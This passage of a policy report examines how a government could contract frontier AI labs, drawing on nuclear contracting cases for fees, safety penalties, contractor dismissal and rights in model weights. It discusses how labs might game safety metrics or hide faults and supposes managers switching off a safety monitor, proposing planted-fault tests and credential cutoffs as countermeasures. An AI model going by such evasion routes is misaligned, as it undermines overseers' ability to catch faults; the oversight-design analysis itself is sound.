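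Fees at Hanford show how far rewards for measured goals can exceed rewards for safety. The National Academies' *Contract Management Metrics* (2021) describes the incentives in Bechtel's contract for the waste treatment plant there. In 2017 officials could award at most $2.4 million for environmental, health and safety performance and nuclear safety combined. The fee for finishing the plant was $179 million if Bechtel finished in March 2021, $119 million if it finished from October 2021 to April 2022, and nothing after December 2022. Each month of delay between March and October 2021 would therefore cost Bechtel about $8.6 million on average, more than three times the most it could be awarded for safety in all of 2017. This comparison leaves out penalties for serious accidents, but it suggests that most of the fee rewarded speed.

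The plant fell behind schedule despite the large reward for speed. By 2021, the plan was to start treating waste at the end of 2023, a year after the completion fee was due to reach zero.

The National Academies saw a use for both objective targets and officials' judgment. They cite a 1994 paper by the economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, who found that combining the two can work in some circumstances where neither would alone. The Energy Department's cleanup office assigned at least 60 percent of the available fee to objective targets and the rest to subjective grades. For an AI project, a target might be finishing a model by a set date, and the grade might cover how honestly the lab reported its faults.

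### The Pentagon's award fees

Graded fees work only if officials are willing to give low grades. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the main evidence on this. The auditors randomly sampled 93 of 597 Pentagon contracts that had award or incentive fees, were active in fiscal years 1999 to 2003 and had at least one transaction of $10 million or more. They read the files, questioned officials about every sampled contract and compared the payments with the programs' results.

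Officials paid 90 percent of the available award fee in the median award-fee contract. GAO estimated that award fees paid totaled $8 billion and found that officials paid most of the fee whether or not programs met their goals. On about half the award-fee contracts, officials also gave the contractor at least one more chance to earn fees it had missed or that they had deferred. These fees came to an estimated $669 million.

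The auditors attributed part of the problem to the criteria officials used to set fees. Many officials graded how well the contractor's managers responded to feedback, how good their proposals were, or whether paperwork arrived on time. The Airborne Laser program was an exception because it linked fees to successful demonstrations of the system.

Formula-based fees were little better at controlling costs. About half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts that GAO reviewed had missed or were likely to miss their target price. Only one achieved significant savings, and its officials already knew from an earlier contract what the work should cost. An AI project would rarely have this advantage, since each large training run may use new methods and more computing power than the last.

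GAO could not tell how the programs would have performed without the fees. The Pentagon had not collected the data for such a comparison, and its own decisions contributed to delays and overruns. GAO also did not examine safety. The audit's clearest lesson for an AI project is that officials may keep paying a contractor whose program is in trouble. An award fee paid almost regardless of results works much like a fixed fee. It wastes the government's money, but by Ramey's reasoning it gives the contractor little reason to cut corners.

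Congress and the agencies later tightened the system. GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately* reports that Congress cut one year's budget for the Joint Strike Fighter by almost $65 million because the program had carried unpaid fees forward. The Air Force saved $20 million on one contract by ending the practice, but some programs continued it and paid up to 84 percent of the available fee for merely satisfactory work. The rewritten rules now ban carrying fees forward, forbid any award fee when overall performance is below satisfactory, and require agencies to collect data on whether the fees work.

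Hanford's officials used a stricter scale. Satisfactory work earned at most half of the award fee, and only excellent work earned more than 90 percent. From 2014 to 2019, Bechtel's scores ranged from about 48 to 71 percent. Officials can therefore withhold a large part of a fee, but strict grades did not prevent the plant's delays and overruns.

### The Energy Department's safety penalties

The Energy Department can also take away money that a contractor has otherwise earned. Its standard clause for laboratories and plants, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), sets three bands of penalty for failures in safety or security:

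| Degree of failure | Cut in the fee otherwise earned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26 to 100 percent | A failure likely to cause death or serious injury; not promptly reporting a loss of top-secret information |
| Second | 11 to 26 percent | A breakdown of the safety management system; a near miss that could have led to a federal accident investigation |
| Third | Up to 11 percent | Not correcting known safety faults effectively; not telling the department about an event the contract requires the contractor to report |

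The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-21 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 16* (2026) has required department officials to follow the rewritten federal rules on contract types since January 2026. The penalty clause is in a separate part of the department's own regulations, where the official text in June 2026 was still the December 2024 version.

In the training-run example, a first-degree failure could cost the lab as little as 26 percent of its $80 million fee, or $20.8 million. Running the test would cost the lab $20 million in fee, so it would gain from the test only if the risk of an accident exceeded 96 percent. If the penalty were 11 percent, or $8.8 million, the lab would never gain from the test. The clause also limits the total cuts in any period to the fee for that period, so it could not penalize a contractor further once the contractor had lost that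 whole fee.

The department has imposed a severe penalty at least once. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers at the laboratory had packed the waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with it. The repository stopped accepting waste for almost three years. For that fiscal year, the department paid the company that ran Los Alamos about $6.25 million of a possible $63 million.

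This case shows that officials will impose a large penalty on the operator of an important laboratory. It is weaker evidence that penalties prevent accidents, because the company already knew that a serious failure could cost it much of its fee. The government also paid hundreds of millions of dollars to recover from the accident, several times what it saved on the fee.

### Scoring safety without rewarding concealment

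A bonus for avoiding accidents would mostly reward luck. If a careful lab had a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year, it would have a 95 percent chance of completing a five-year contract without one. A careless lab with a 4 percent annual risk would have an 82 percent chance, so both would usually collect the bonus.

Penalties for smaller failures give officials more to judge but may encourage a lab to hide those failures. If reporting a fault costs a lab 10 percent of its fee, and officials who discover a hidden fault take 40 percent, then hiding it pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. To counter this, the Energy Department's clause directs officials to consider a smaller penalty when the contractor finds the problem itself. Failing to report can also bring a penalty. Both measures help, but they depend on inspectors having a good chance of finding what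 the contractor leaves out.

Hanford's grading guide also marked a contractor down if the contractor itself had identified and promptly reported less than about 75 percent of known problems. This rewards openness, but a contractor can inflate the figure by reporting trivial problems. If it reports 60 problems and inspectors find another 40, it scores 60 percent. If it then reports another 60 problems, all trivial, its score rises to 75 percent.

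An AI project should therefore base its scores on facts that public engineers can check for themselves:

| Weak measure | How a lab could improve it without becoming safer | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents the lab reports | Report fewer | Speed and completeness of reports, checked against the project's own copy of the logs |
| Dangerous behavior in the lab's own tests | Run easier tests | Results of tests that public engineers write and the lab has not seen |
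| Number of known security breaches | Look for fewer | Share of staged break-ins that the lab detects and reports |
| Number of safety reviews completed | Hurry the reviews | Share of deliberately planted faults that the reviews find |

Planted faults are especially useful because the project knows which faults the lab should find. If engineers secretly put 20 faults into a test version of a model and the lab reports 15 of them, it scores 75 percent. Hiding a fault can only lower this score. The lab might still become good at finding the kinds of faults the engineers like to plant, so the engineers would have to keep inventing new kinds.

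None of these measures covers everything that matters. Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies to safety scores too, because a large bonus for finding planted faults would draw staff away from dangers nobody has thought to test for. Combining modest bonuses with a fixed fee and reimbursement for approved safety work would probably do less harm than tying a large bonus to any single measure.

### How indemnity changes the calculation

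So far the lab has risked only its fee, as if the government had promised to pay for all the damage from an accident. Neighbors of the Rocky Flats plant, for example, received a settlement that the government paid for its contractors. If the lab instead had to pay some damage itself, the incentive-fee test would pay when:

p > 20 ÷ (80 + damage the lab must pay, in millions of dollars)

With full indemnity, the threshold is 25 percent, as before. If the lab had to pay the first $1.92 billion of the $10 billion in damage, the threshold would fall to 1 percent, the level at which the test is worthwhile for society. The lab would then stand to lose $2 billion, including its fee, which is 20 percent of the harm and equal to its share of the test's cost.

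If the lab had to pay for all the damage, it would instead test too much. Because the state would pay for most of the test, the threshold would fall to about 0.2 percent, and the lab would want a $100 million test that prevented an average of only $20 million in damage. A partial indemnity that starts above a large fixed amount would therefore be better than either extreme.

A large lab might be able to pay $1.92 billion, which is less than six weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026. But a lab cannot pay more than it owns, so if an accident could do damage far beyond its resources, even full legal liability would not make it weigh all the harm. For risks of that size, the project would have to rely on its own engineers' power to refuse the run.

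## Ending a contract and keeping the work going

An engineer who refuses an unsafe training run stops that run, but the lab keeps its contract. If the lab goes on proposing unsafe work or hides its faults, the project can dismiss it as a last resort. Supporters of hiring the labs count this power among the main advantages of a contract. Sitaraman and Pascal's argument about dependence suggests that a government might not dare to dismiss a lab, because nobody else could finish the work.

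### The government's legal powers

US contracts normally let the government end work early in two ways. It can terminate for default if the contractor fails in some way, such as missing a deadline or breaching safety requirements, or for convenience without any fault by the contractor. After a termination for convenience, the contractor recovers its allowable costs, the expense of winding up and a fee for the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. If a lab had finished 60 percent of a training run that carried an $80 million fee, it would keep about $48 million of that fee.

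Officials take a risk when they end a contract for default, because the contractor can challenge the decision in court. If the contractor wins, the standard clause treats the termination as one for convenience.

The government can terminate a contract for convenience even if its officials forget to include a clause allowing it. The Army canceled a housing contract with G. L. Christian and Associates at Fort Polk, Louisiana, because it was deactivating the post. The contract had no termination clause. In 1963 the US Court of Claims held that purchasing regulations required one, so the contract had to be read as if it included one. This rule, the Christian doctrine, covers only mandatory clauses that express an important purchasing policy.

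The doctrine probably doesn't help with an other transaction agreement, a US government agreement that falls outside most standard procurement rules. No regulation requires the clause in such an agreement, so a court would have no required clause to read into it.

A project might also want a step-in right, which lets a customer take over a contractor's operations temporarily. For example, public engineers could run a lab's cluster for 30 days while officials investigated a breach. A slower option is recompetition, in which the government opens an expiring contract to new bidders while the site and most of the staff stay in place.

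| Power | Standard US contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | Applies even if the parties leave out the required clause | The parties must negotiate it |
| Termination for default | The required clauses normally provide it | The parties should define default and its consequences; otherwise the project relies on general contract law |
| Step-in right | The parties must negotiate it | The parties must negotiate it |
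| Recompetition | The usual course when a contract expires, though officials can justify an exception | A weaker duty to seek competition |
| Help from the outgoing contractor | Officials can add a standard clause on continuity of services | The parties must negotiate it |

### Brookhaven and Los Alamos

In January 1997, staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island found high levels of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in groundwater near a research reactor. The reactor's fuel pool had leaked for up to 12 years, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997). In 1994 an engineer had proposed monitoring wells that would cost at most $30,000, but laboratory and department officials gave them low priority. The leak posed little threat to public health, but it destroyed local trust in the laboratory.

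On May 1, 1997, the energy secretary, Federico Peña, dismissed Associated Universities, the nonprofit that had run Brookhaven for 50 years. The Energy Department had never before unilaterally ended a contract in such circumstances, according to Government Executive's *DOE Cancels Lab Contract* (1997). Peña's advisers chose to end the contract for convenience rather than for default to avoid a legal challenge about performance. The department had rated the contractor's safety and environmental work good or excellent for years, and it lowered the latest grade to "marginal" only after announcing the dismissal. Lenient grades therefore waste award fees and weaken a later case for default.

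Associated Universities stayed until a successor was ready. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the research organization Battelle and the State University of New York at Stony Brook would take over in January 1998 under a five-year, $2 billion contract. The department was almost certain that Brookhaven's roughly 3,200 employees would have no break in employment. However, GAO noted that dismissing the contractor did not fix the department's own confused lines of responsibility.

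In 2003, the Energy Department decided to open the contract to run Los Alamos to competition for the first time. APS News (2006) attributes the decision to a series of safety, security and financial problems under the University of California. The university's new consortium with Bechtel won the contract in December 2005.

The handover took about five months. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Integrated Project Execution Plan for Contract Transition* (2006), the consortium's schedule contained 913 activities. The consortium sent job offers to all existing employees from March 15, inspected the buildings and reviewed the laboratory's procedures. The university kept the research going until May 31, and the consortium took over the next day.

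The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007) put the cost of the transition at about $13 million and found that the department had generally managed it well. But the consortium had inherited 58 problems in areas including fire protection and computer security. It also expected its expenses to exceed the university's by about $176 million because of higher pay and benefits, larger fees and state taxes.

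After the waste-drum accident that had also cut its fee, the consortium failed to earn the contract extensions it needed. Triad National Security took over in November 2018. Its members are Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California, which stayed on through two competitions, with different partners after each.

Recent changes follow the same pattern. In 2026 the department gave the contract for Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, to SURATech, a new company formed by the existing operator and Virginia Tech. WVTF's *Virginia Tech awarded contract to help operate Jefferson Lab* (2026) reports that every current employee was to get a new contract, although about 7 percent of the workforce had been laid off or had resigned earlier in the year. The department also renewed the existing operator's contract at Argonne National Laboratory, according to the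 University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. Bennet's *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* (2026) reports that officials used their last option to keep the operator at Savannah River, the site DuPont built, until September 2027.

### Sellafield and the Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain has removed private operators more completely. Sellafield, in northwest England, is the country's largest and most hazardous nuclear site. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, owns the site, and a separate company, Sellafield Limited, runs it. In 2008 the authority handed ownership of Sellafield Limited to Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of three engineering and nuclear firms, for up to 17 years.

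Work ran late and over budget, but the authority continued the agreement in 2013. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2015* (2015), a member of Parliament complained that the government had reached its review point without preparing an alternative. The authority had told Parliament that it considered two alternatives and judged an extension the best option. It started a full review of the options in March 2014 and decided to terminate the agreement for convenience in January 2015.

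Breaking the contract would cost only about £430,000, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Sellafield site* (2015). That was less than 0.2 percent of the £237 million in fees the authority had paid Sellafield Limited over the first five years. The £430,000 does not include handover costs. The authority planned to take back the company's shares in March 2016, and the consortium's managers were to leave gradually over the next six months. Modern Power Systems' *NMR loses £9bn nuclear clean-up contract* puts the workforce at 10,000. Most of them would keep their jobs at Sellafield Limited, because only the company's owner was changing.

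The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes and maintains British nuclear warheads, had a similar structure. A consortium of Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco owned the operating company under a 25-year contract awarded in 1999. The defense ministry owned the sites and held a golden share, which let it outvote the other owners, according to Newbury Today's *Ministry of Defence to manage AWE in government renationalisation*.

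The ministry began considering other arrangements in July 2019, and in November 2020 it gave the consortium notice to leave on June 30, 2021. The ministry credited the contract with bringing stability, in a statement published in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd November 2020* (2020). Reuters reported that the government wanted more agility and better value for money. The company then passed into public ownership with a new chair and board.

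Putting a contract out to bid again can also fail. After a flawed competition for the cleanup of 12 other British nuclear sites, the authority ended the winner's contract nine years early. It gave two years' notice and took over management in September 2019, according to the National Audit Office (2020).

### Why the work continued

In all of these cases the state owned the site and the equipment. The contractor supplied senior managers for a large workforce that had few comparable employers nearby. At the American laboratories most staff kept their jobs under a new employer, and at the two British sites their employer stayed the same.

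The outgoing contractors also cooperated for months. This was possible because officials were unhappy with the contractors' management, or wanted a different structure, but still thought it safe to leave them in charge. If a project dismissed an AI lab for secretly copying weights, it could not leave that lab running the cluster for another five months.

These cases show that a state can replace an operator, but they are weaker evidence that the new operator does better. The waste-drum accident happened under the consortium that had won the Los Alamos contract partly because of the university's failures.

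### Dismissing a lab from a state-owned cluster

Suppose a lab is halfway through a training run on the project's machines when public engineers discover that the lab's managers have switched off a safety monitor. The project decides to replace the lab.

1. **Credentials.** Before giving notice, the project's administrators pause the run and cancel the lab's passwords, security keys and remote access. They also shut out any AI agents that the lab uses to write code or manage the machines. This works only if public employees hold the highest administrator accounts.
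2. **Weights.** The engineers save the latest checkpoint and the other data that the training program needs to resume from that point. They record a digital fingerprint of the files, so that they can detect later changes, and test the model for tampering.
3. **Code.** They rebuild the training program on clean machines and look for hidden ways back in. The next operator can use any code that the project owns, but it needs a license for code that the old lab brought with it.
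4. **Chips and leases.** The machines stay where they are. If the project rents the building or buys cloud capacity in its own name, those agreements continue too.
5. **Staff.** The new operator offers jobs to the people on site, as at Los Alamos. Some will refuse, because the old lab can offer them commercial work and they may own its shares.
6. **Know-how.** The new team interviews the people who stay, reads the records of failed experiments and repeats a small training run whose result the project already knows. If the results match, the team restarts the large run.

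The project might lose weeks or months at the last two steps. A $10 billion cluster with a useful life of five years loses about $167 million in value each month it sits idle. That gives officials a reason to tolerate a bad contractor, but the project would still have everything it physically needs to continue.

### Dismissing a lab that uses its own machines

If the training run is on the lab's cluster, the project cannot cut off access for the people who control the machines. If the lab refuses to deliver what the contract requires, it can keep working with the weights while the dispute is in court.

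If the lab cooperates and sends the weights and code, the project can check that they work, but it cannot prove that the lab has deleted every other copy. The code may depend on internal tools that the contract does not cover. Code tuned for Google's chips would also need substantial changes to run well on Nvidia's.

The project would then need somewhere to run the model. It can take over one of the lab's cloud leases only if the lease or the cloud company allows it. The project may still have to pay for part of an unused lease if the lab needed that capacity for the public work. Finding other machines could take more than a year, judging by how far in advance Anthropic buys its own.

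The staff have little reason to move, since the lab still has other products for them to build. Their know-how therefore stays with the lab, which could use it to compete with the project.

In this version the project can legally dismiss the lab but may be unable to continue the work without it. Sitaraman and Pascal's worry about dependence applies most strongly here. The nuclear cases support the hiring view mainly when the state owns the clusters.

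### Remedies and their security costs

The British cases suggest putting the public work in a separate company that employs the staff, holds the leases and owns or licenses the code. The state could hold a golden share and an option to buy the company at a price fixed by formula. If the state dismissed the parent, the company would change owners and carry on. A parent that uses the same researchers for its commercial models would resist this, and its best people might never join the separate company. The arrangement adds little security risk because it creates no extra copies of the weights, and it limits how many of the parent's employees need access.

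Escrow means depositing the weights and code with a third party, which releases them after an agreed event, such as the lab's bankruptcy or dismissal. Deposits go out of date quickly. If a $1 billion run lasts four months and the lab makes monthly deposits, a dismissal just before the next deposit could waste about $250 million of training. Weekly deposits would cut the loss to about $60 million but give attackers more transfers to try to intercept.

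If each copy of the weights had an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen each year, adding an escrow copy to a single original would raise the yearly chance of a theft to almost 4 percent. Encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among several holders would reduce this risk, but it would also slow an urgent release. A state that already keeps the weights on its own cluster gains little from escrow.

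A second contractor gives more protection, because it has people who can continue the work. The project could pay another lab to study the code, attend technical reviews and train smaller models with the same methods. It could also check the first lab's claims, as the two naval reactor laboratories check each other's designs. But the second lab would probably be a commercial rival of the first, and many more people would have access to the most sensitive methods. The project could limit this exposure by having the second team work only at the state's site and forbidding it to remove files.

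Staff-transfer clauses cost less. British regulations often transfer employees automatically to the contractor that takes over their service, but the United States has no general equivalent. The contract could require the outgoing lab to release its staff from noncompete agreements and let them keep shares they would otherwise forfeit, but it could not force anyone to accept the new job. An angry employee who transfers may keep access to the weights, so the project would also have to watch for insider threats and should recheck everyone's access at the handover.

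Finally, the project could rehearse taking over from the lab. Twice a year, a second team could restore a recent checkpoint, rebuild the code from the written instructions and continue training for a day without the lab's help. Any question the team had to ask would reveal missing documentation. The drill would temporarily give more people access to the weights, so it should take place inside the guarded facility.

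On a state-owned cluster, a separate company and regular rehearsals would probably give the most protection for the least added risk of theft. If the project starts on a lab's own cluster, even a perfect escrow deposit would be of little use until the project had chips to run it on, so it should reserve computing capacity in its own name before it depends on the lab.

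## Who owns the model weights, code and data

If a public project replaces a lab, it can continue the work only if it has the weights and code and the legal right to use them. Supporters of a public project disagree about whether paying for the work should give the project this control. MacAskill would have the project own the resulting models, while Belfield expects companies to take part willingly only if they can profit from the models. American law usually lets the contractor own what it develops and gives the government a license to use it.

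### Inventions made with public money

The first rules for nuclear work favored the government. DuPont gave up its patent rights at Hanford. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government owns any invention useful in atomic energy that a contractor makes under an atomic energy contract, unless the agency waives its claim. A 1974 law applied a similar rule to other federal energy research.

The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 reversed this approach for small businesses, universities and other nonprofits. They may keep ownership of their inventions, and the government receives a free license for its own purposes. Supporters of the act pointed out that the government had licensed fewer than 5 percent of the roughly 28,000 patents it held. Critics replied that many of these patents covered military inventions that contractors had declined to own, so the low figure did not prove that public ownership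 kept good inventions off the market.

In 1984 Congress extended the act to nonprofits that run government-owned laboratories. At Energy Department facilities devoted mainly to nuclear weapons or naval propulsion, the government may still keep title to inventions from those programs. Agencies can also keep title in exceptional circumstances or to protect intelligence work. A secret AI project might qualify on either ground.

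Most frontier labs are too large for the Bayh-Dole Act to cover. A 1983 presidential memorandum told agencies to offer large companies similar terms where other laws allowed it, but energy laws still give ownership to the government by default. Under an ordinary Energy Department research contract, Anthropic would therefore need a waiver to own the inventions it made under that contract.

Bayh–Dole also gives agencies a march-in right, the power to make the owner of a publicly funded invention license it to someone else. An agency can use it if, for example, the owner is not putting the invention to practical use or is not meeting a health or safety need. The National Institutes of Health rejected several petitions to march in, many of them about drug prices. Before August 2025, no agency had ever used the power to force a license. That month, the Commerce Department announced that it was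 starting the process against Harvard University. The administration was in a much wider dispute with Harvard at the time, so the announcement is weak evidence that agencies will use the power routinely.

March-in would be of limited use to an AI project even if agencies used it often, because it applies only to inventions. If a lab patented a training method, the government could license the method to a second lab, but it could not use march-in to obtain the first lab's weights.

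### How funding determines data rights

Separate rules cover technical data, such as drawings and test results, and software. Under the Pentagon's long-standing purchasing rules, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development:

| Category | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government | Use, change or publish the material, and let anyone else do so |
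| Government-purpose rights | Both sides | Use it, and share it with other contractors for government work but not for commercial sale; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Limited rights, for technical data | The contractor | Use and copy it inside the government, with few exceptions for sharing it outside |
| Restricted rights, for software | The contractor | Run each copy on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it |

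The contractor normally still owns the material in all four cases. Unlimited rights let the government give software to a competitor, but they don't stop the original developer from selling it.

If a company spends $1 million developing a program and the Pentagon spends $99 million, the government gets only government-purpose rights in the parts that both paid for, regardless of each side's share. The parties are supposed to determine rights separately for the smallest practicable parts, so a privately funded module inside a public program can keep its own restrictions.

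A contractor can charge some of its general research to a pool of indirect costs and recover part of that pool through its government contracts, but the rules still count this research as privately funded. A lab could therefore recover some of its research costs from the public while the government gets only the narrowest rights in the results.

The categories also apply mainly to material developed for the government. For ordinary commercial software, the Pentagon usually accepts the license that other customers get. A frontier lab would probably claim that its existing model is a commercial product, and the project would have to negotiate for any broader rights.

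### The F-35's missing technical data

A license is useful only if the contractor also has to deliver the material. When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 in 2001, it gave the company broad responsibility for the aircraft's performance and support, and did not buy all the technical data that others would need to maintain the plane. This spared the government from paying for data before anyone knew exactly which parts would need repair.

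The military later found that it could not easily take over the work or open it to competition. In 2023 GAO reported that the F-35 fleet could perform at least one of its missions only about 55 percent of the time. The causes included a lack of technical data, shortages of spare parts and delays in setting up repair depots. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, called the original arrangement a serious mistake that had created a lasting monopoly. He promised that for its next fighter, the Air Force would secure the rights it needed from the start.

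An AI project could make the mistake of paying for access to a model without buying the training code, the records of failed experiments or the tools that prepare the data. It could then use the model but might be unable to correct a fault without help from the lab that made it.

### The Genesis Mission agreements

The Energy Department has newer terms for the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in scientific research. Under its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), the company signs a funding agreement with the department, then negotiates a project agreement with its partners, which may include a national laboratory. The funding agreement covers inventions and data, and leaves the partners to divide most rights in the models.

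The main terms are:

| Item | Terms in the samples |
|---|---|
| Inventions | The company may keep title; the government gets a permanent, free license |
| Data delivered to the government | The company can keep most of it confidential for a fixed period, and the government then gets unlimited rights |
| Models and code brought to the project | The original owner keeps them and licenses them for the project's work |
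| New models and code | A partner owns what it develops alone; partners jointly own what they develop together |
| Fine-tuned models | The partners choose among three ownership options |

A fine-tuned model is an existing model that has been trained further for a particular purpose. Under the first option, whoever does the extra training owns the new weights. Under the second, the partners own them jointly. Under the third, the national laboratory owns the model's architecture (its internal design) and training code, and the company owns the weights for the particular task. The partners then license their parts to each other for government purposes and the project's work.

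Under all three options, the fine-tuned model depends on the base model, and the sample data use agreement lets the partners use a company's earlier models only for the project's work. They need a separate license to keep using them afterwards. A national laboratory could therefore co-own a fine-tuned model that it has no clear right to run after the project ends. However, the company must also certify that it has enough rights for the model to run on the government's shared science platform, so the department could argue that it may keep using the model. The two provisions seem to conflict, so a project should settle this before training begins.

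The terms on improvements are also incomplete. The definition of an "AI artifact" covers anything the partners create, use or improve during the work, including weights, prompts and outputs. But the ownership rules distinguish only between what a partner already had and what the partners develop. If a company made its base model faster during the project, it could call the result an improved version of its own property, and the laboratory could call it a new joint product.

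The partners must also decide who may deploy the finished model. One option gives the company a permanent license to distribute it for use in the United States, while the government and the laboratory keep most unpublished material confidential for two years. Another gives the distribution rights to the department and the laboratory's operator, and bars the company from distributing the model except to its own support contractors. This gives the public much more control, but a frontier lab would probably charge more for it.

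Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026) passes similar terms on to companies working for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago that a contractor runs for the department. For proprietary work, a company can normally protect its curated data and models for up to five years, after which the government gets unlimited rights in what it received. For open research, the government gets unlimited rights immediately, and the matching sample agreement commits the partners to releasing the weights under an open-source license. The clause requires a project agreement to allocate rights in AI models but does not set the allocation.

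Both documents would need major changes for a secret project by several governments. The sample funding agreement covers only unclassified work. It bars foreign governments and international organizations from taking part unless the department grants a waiver. For two years after the work ends, the company also needs the department's approval to give unpublished results to foreign-controlled organizations. Releases to the general public under a free license are exempt. These restrictions could therefore block a private transfer to Britain but allow worldwide publication, subject to export controls and the partners' agreement.

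### The General Services Administration's AI terms

A government that buys access to a model gets different rights. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys commercial products and services for federal agencies, issued its first draft of standard AI terms. The draft required an irrevocable license to use the contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). The contractor would keep its base model, but a version fine-tuned under the contract would belong to the government, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The draft would also automatically transfer the contractor's rights in improvements made from government data to the government (Holland & Knight, 2026).

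After criticism from industry, GSA narrowed these demands. The June draft dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It applies when GSA buys a product with a language model as a material feature and the government's data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let it act before formal rulemaking. The terms could therefore still change.

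Under the final clause, the government gets a license to use the model, and the contractor keeps the base model and its earlier technology. The government owns its data and any custom versions developed for it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The contractor cannot train on government data for other customers unless the contract expressly allows it.

The contractor also keeps what Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes as general capability gains, as long as they do not incorporate, reveal or derive from government data. For example, if a company's engineers learned on a government job how to make a model respond faster, they could probably use the technique in every product. But the company and the agency might disagree about whether the improvement derived from government data if the engineers learned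 it by studying the government's prompts.

Owning a custom model does not guarantee that the government keeps it. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete fine-tuned weights and backups unless the contracting officer orders otherwise in writing, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Deletion protects confidential data, but the government could lose a model the public paid to develop if an official forgets to request a copy.

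### A private model with publicly funded training

Suppose a company brings the project a model it trained with $1 billion of its own money. The project pays the company $200 million to train the model further on classified reports of cyberattacks, with help from a national laboratory. During the work, the company's engineers invent a method that lets the model learn from fewer examples. The company later uses the method in its next commercial model.

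The table compares the Pentagon's standard terms with the Genesis samples, assuming that the partners choose joint ownership of fine-tuned weights and adapt the samples for classified work:

| Item | Standard Pentagon terms | Genesis terms with joint ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Company owns them; government gets a commercial license or the narrow rights for private work | Company owns them; partners may use them for the project |
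| Classified reports | Government keeps them | Government keeps them |
| Further-trained weights | Company owns them; government probably gets government-purpose rights | Company and the laboratory's operator own them jointly |
| Patent on the training method | Company normally owns it; government gets a free license | Company may keep it; government gets a free license |
| Next commercial model | Company owns it | Company owns it, but using the project's weights or code could bring restrictions |

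The company and the government could disagree about the further-trained weights even under the Pentagon's rules. Training usually changes numbers throughout the model, and one can write the result as:

new weights = original weights + change

The company paid for the original weights, and the project paid to change them. If the parties treat the new weights as one item, the funding is mixed and the government gets government-purpose rights, so it could give the model to a second contractor for public work. But the company might argue that the change is a separate part. If that argument succeeded, the government would have unlimited rights in the change but only narrow rights in the original weights, without which the change is useless.

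This argument is stronger if the company stores the change in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original model. A company could therefore strengthen its legal position through an engineering choice that officials might not notice. The project should require a complete working model and a license for all of it, however the company divides the files.

The government's rights to the patent on the training method also depend on timing. The Genesis terms cover an invention if the company either thinks of it or first makes it work during the project. If the engineers had the idea a year before the project but first made it work at public expense, the government would still get a license. If they had already made it work before the project, the government would get no rights to it without a separate agreement. Unpatented know-how would be even harder for the government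 to claim.

The company's obligations also depend on how it transfers the method. If its engineers write new code from what they have learned, the government would normally have no claim to the next model or its profits. If they copy code developed for the project, the Genesis samples require them to coordinate with their partners before selling it. If they train the new model on answers from the project's model, they are using project outputs, which the samples also count as AI artifacts.

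Classification could stop the company from using the weights, code and data even if it owns them all. Models sometimes reproduce their training data, so the government would probably treat weights trained on secret reports as classified. The company could not then put them on its commercial servers. It might still be allowed to use the training method if the method revealed nothing about the reports, but the project and the company should agree on who decides this and how quickly. Without such an agreement, a slow review could delay the company's next product by months.

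### Weights as software or data

The Pentagon's definitions of software and data predate modern AI and do not clearly cover model weights. Software means programs and code, and related material that would let someone recreate a program. Databases are a separate category, and technical data means recorded scientific or technical information. Weights resemble data because they are a list of numbers, but they also resemble part of a program because a model cannot work without them.

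Whether a company's privately trained weights count as software or technical data could have large practical effects. If they are software, restricted rights would let the government run each copy on only one computer at a time, which would be nearly useless for a model that needs many machines. If they are technical data, limited rights would let officials copy the weights throughout the government but would mostly prevent officials from giving copies to another contractor.

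Fermilab's clause has a similar problem. It provides a notice that companies can use to protect privately developed data, but it excludes software from that category and provides no matching notice for private software. The government gets unlimited rights in delivered material that lacks an authorized notice, so a company that handed over its base model could lose protection if a court decided that weights were software. The company could respond that a second definition of the category, later in the clause, doesn't exclude software.

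Copyright in model weights is uncertain as well. American copyright requires a human author, and no person chooses the individual numbers in a trained model. The sample agreement for open Genesis projects has the partners assert copyright in the weights, but a contract cannot make weights eligible for copyright. If weights are not eligible, a company must rely on secrecy and contracts to control them. The government would have the same difficulty if weights it owned were leaked.

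A contract can avoid many of these disputes by naming weights directly, as the Genesis definitions do. For a frontier project, it should also:

- list what the company brings on the first day, with digital fingerprints of the files
- require delivery of the final weights, checkpoints, training code and logs
- give the project and any later contractor a permanent license to run and retrain the base model
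- state which methods, code and outputs the company may use in its own products

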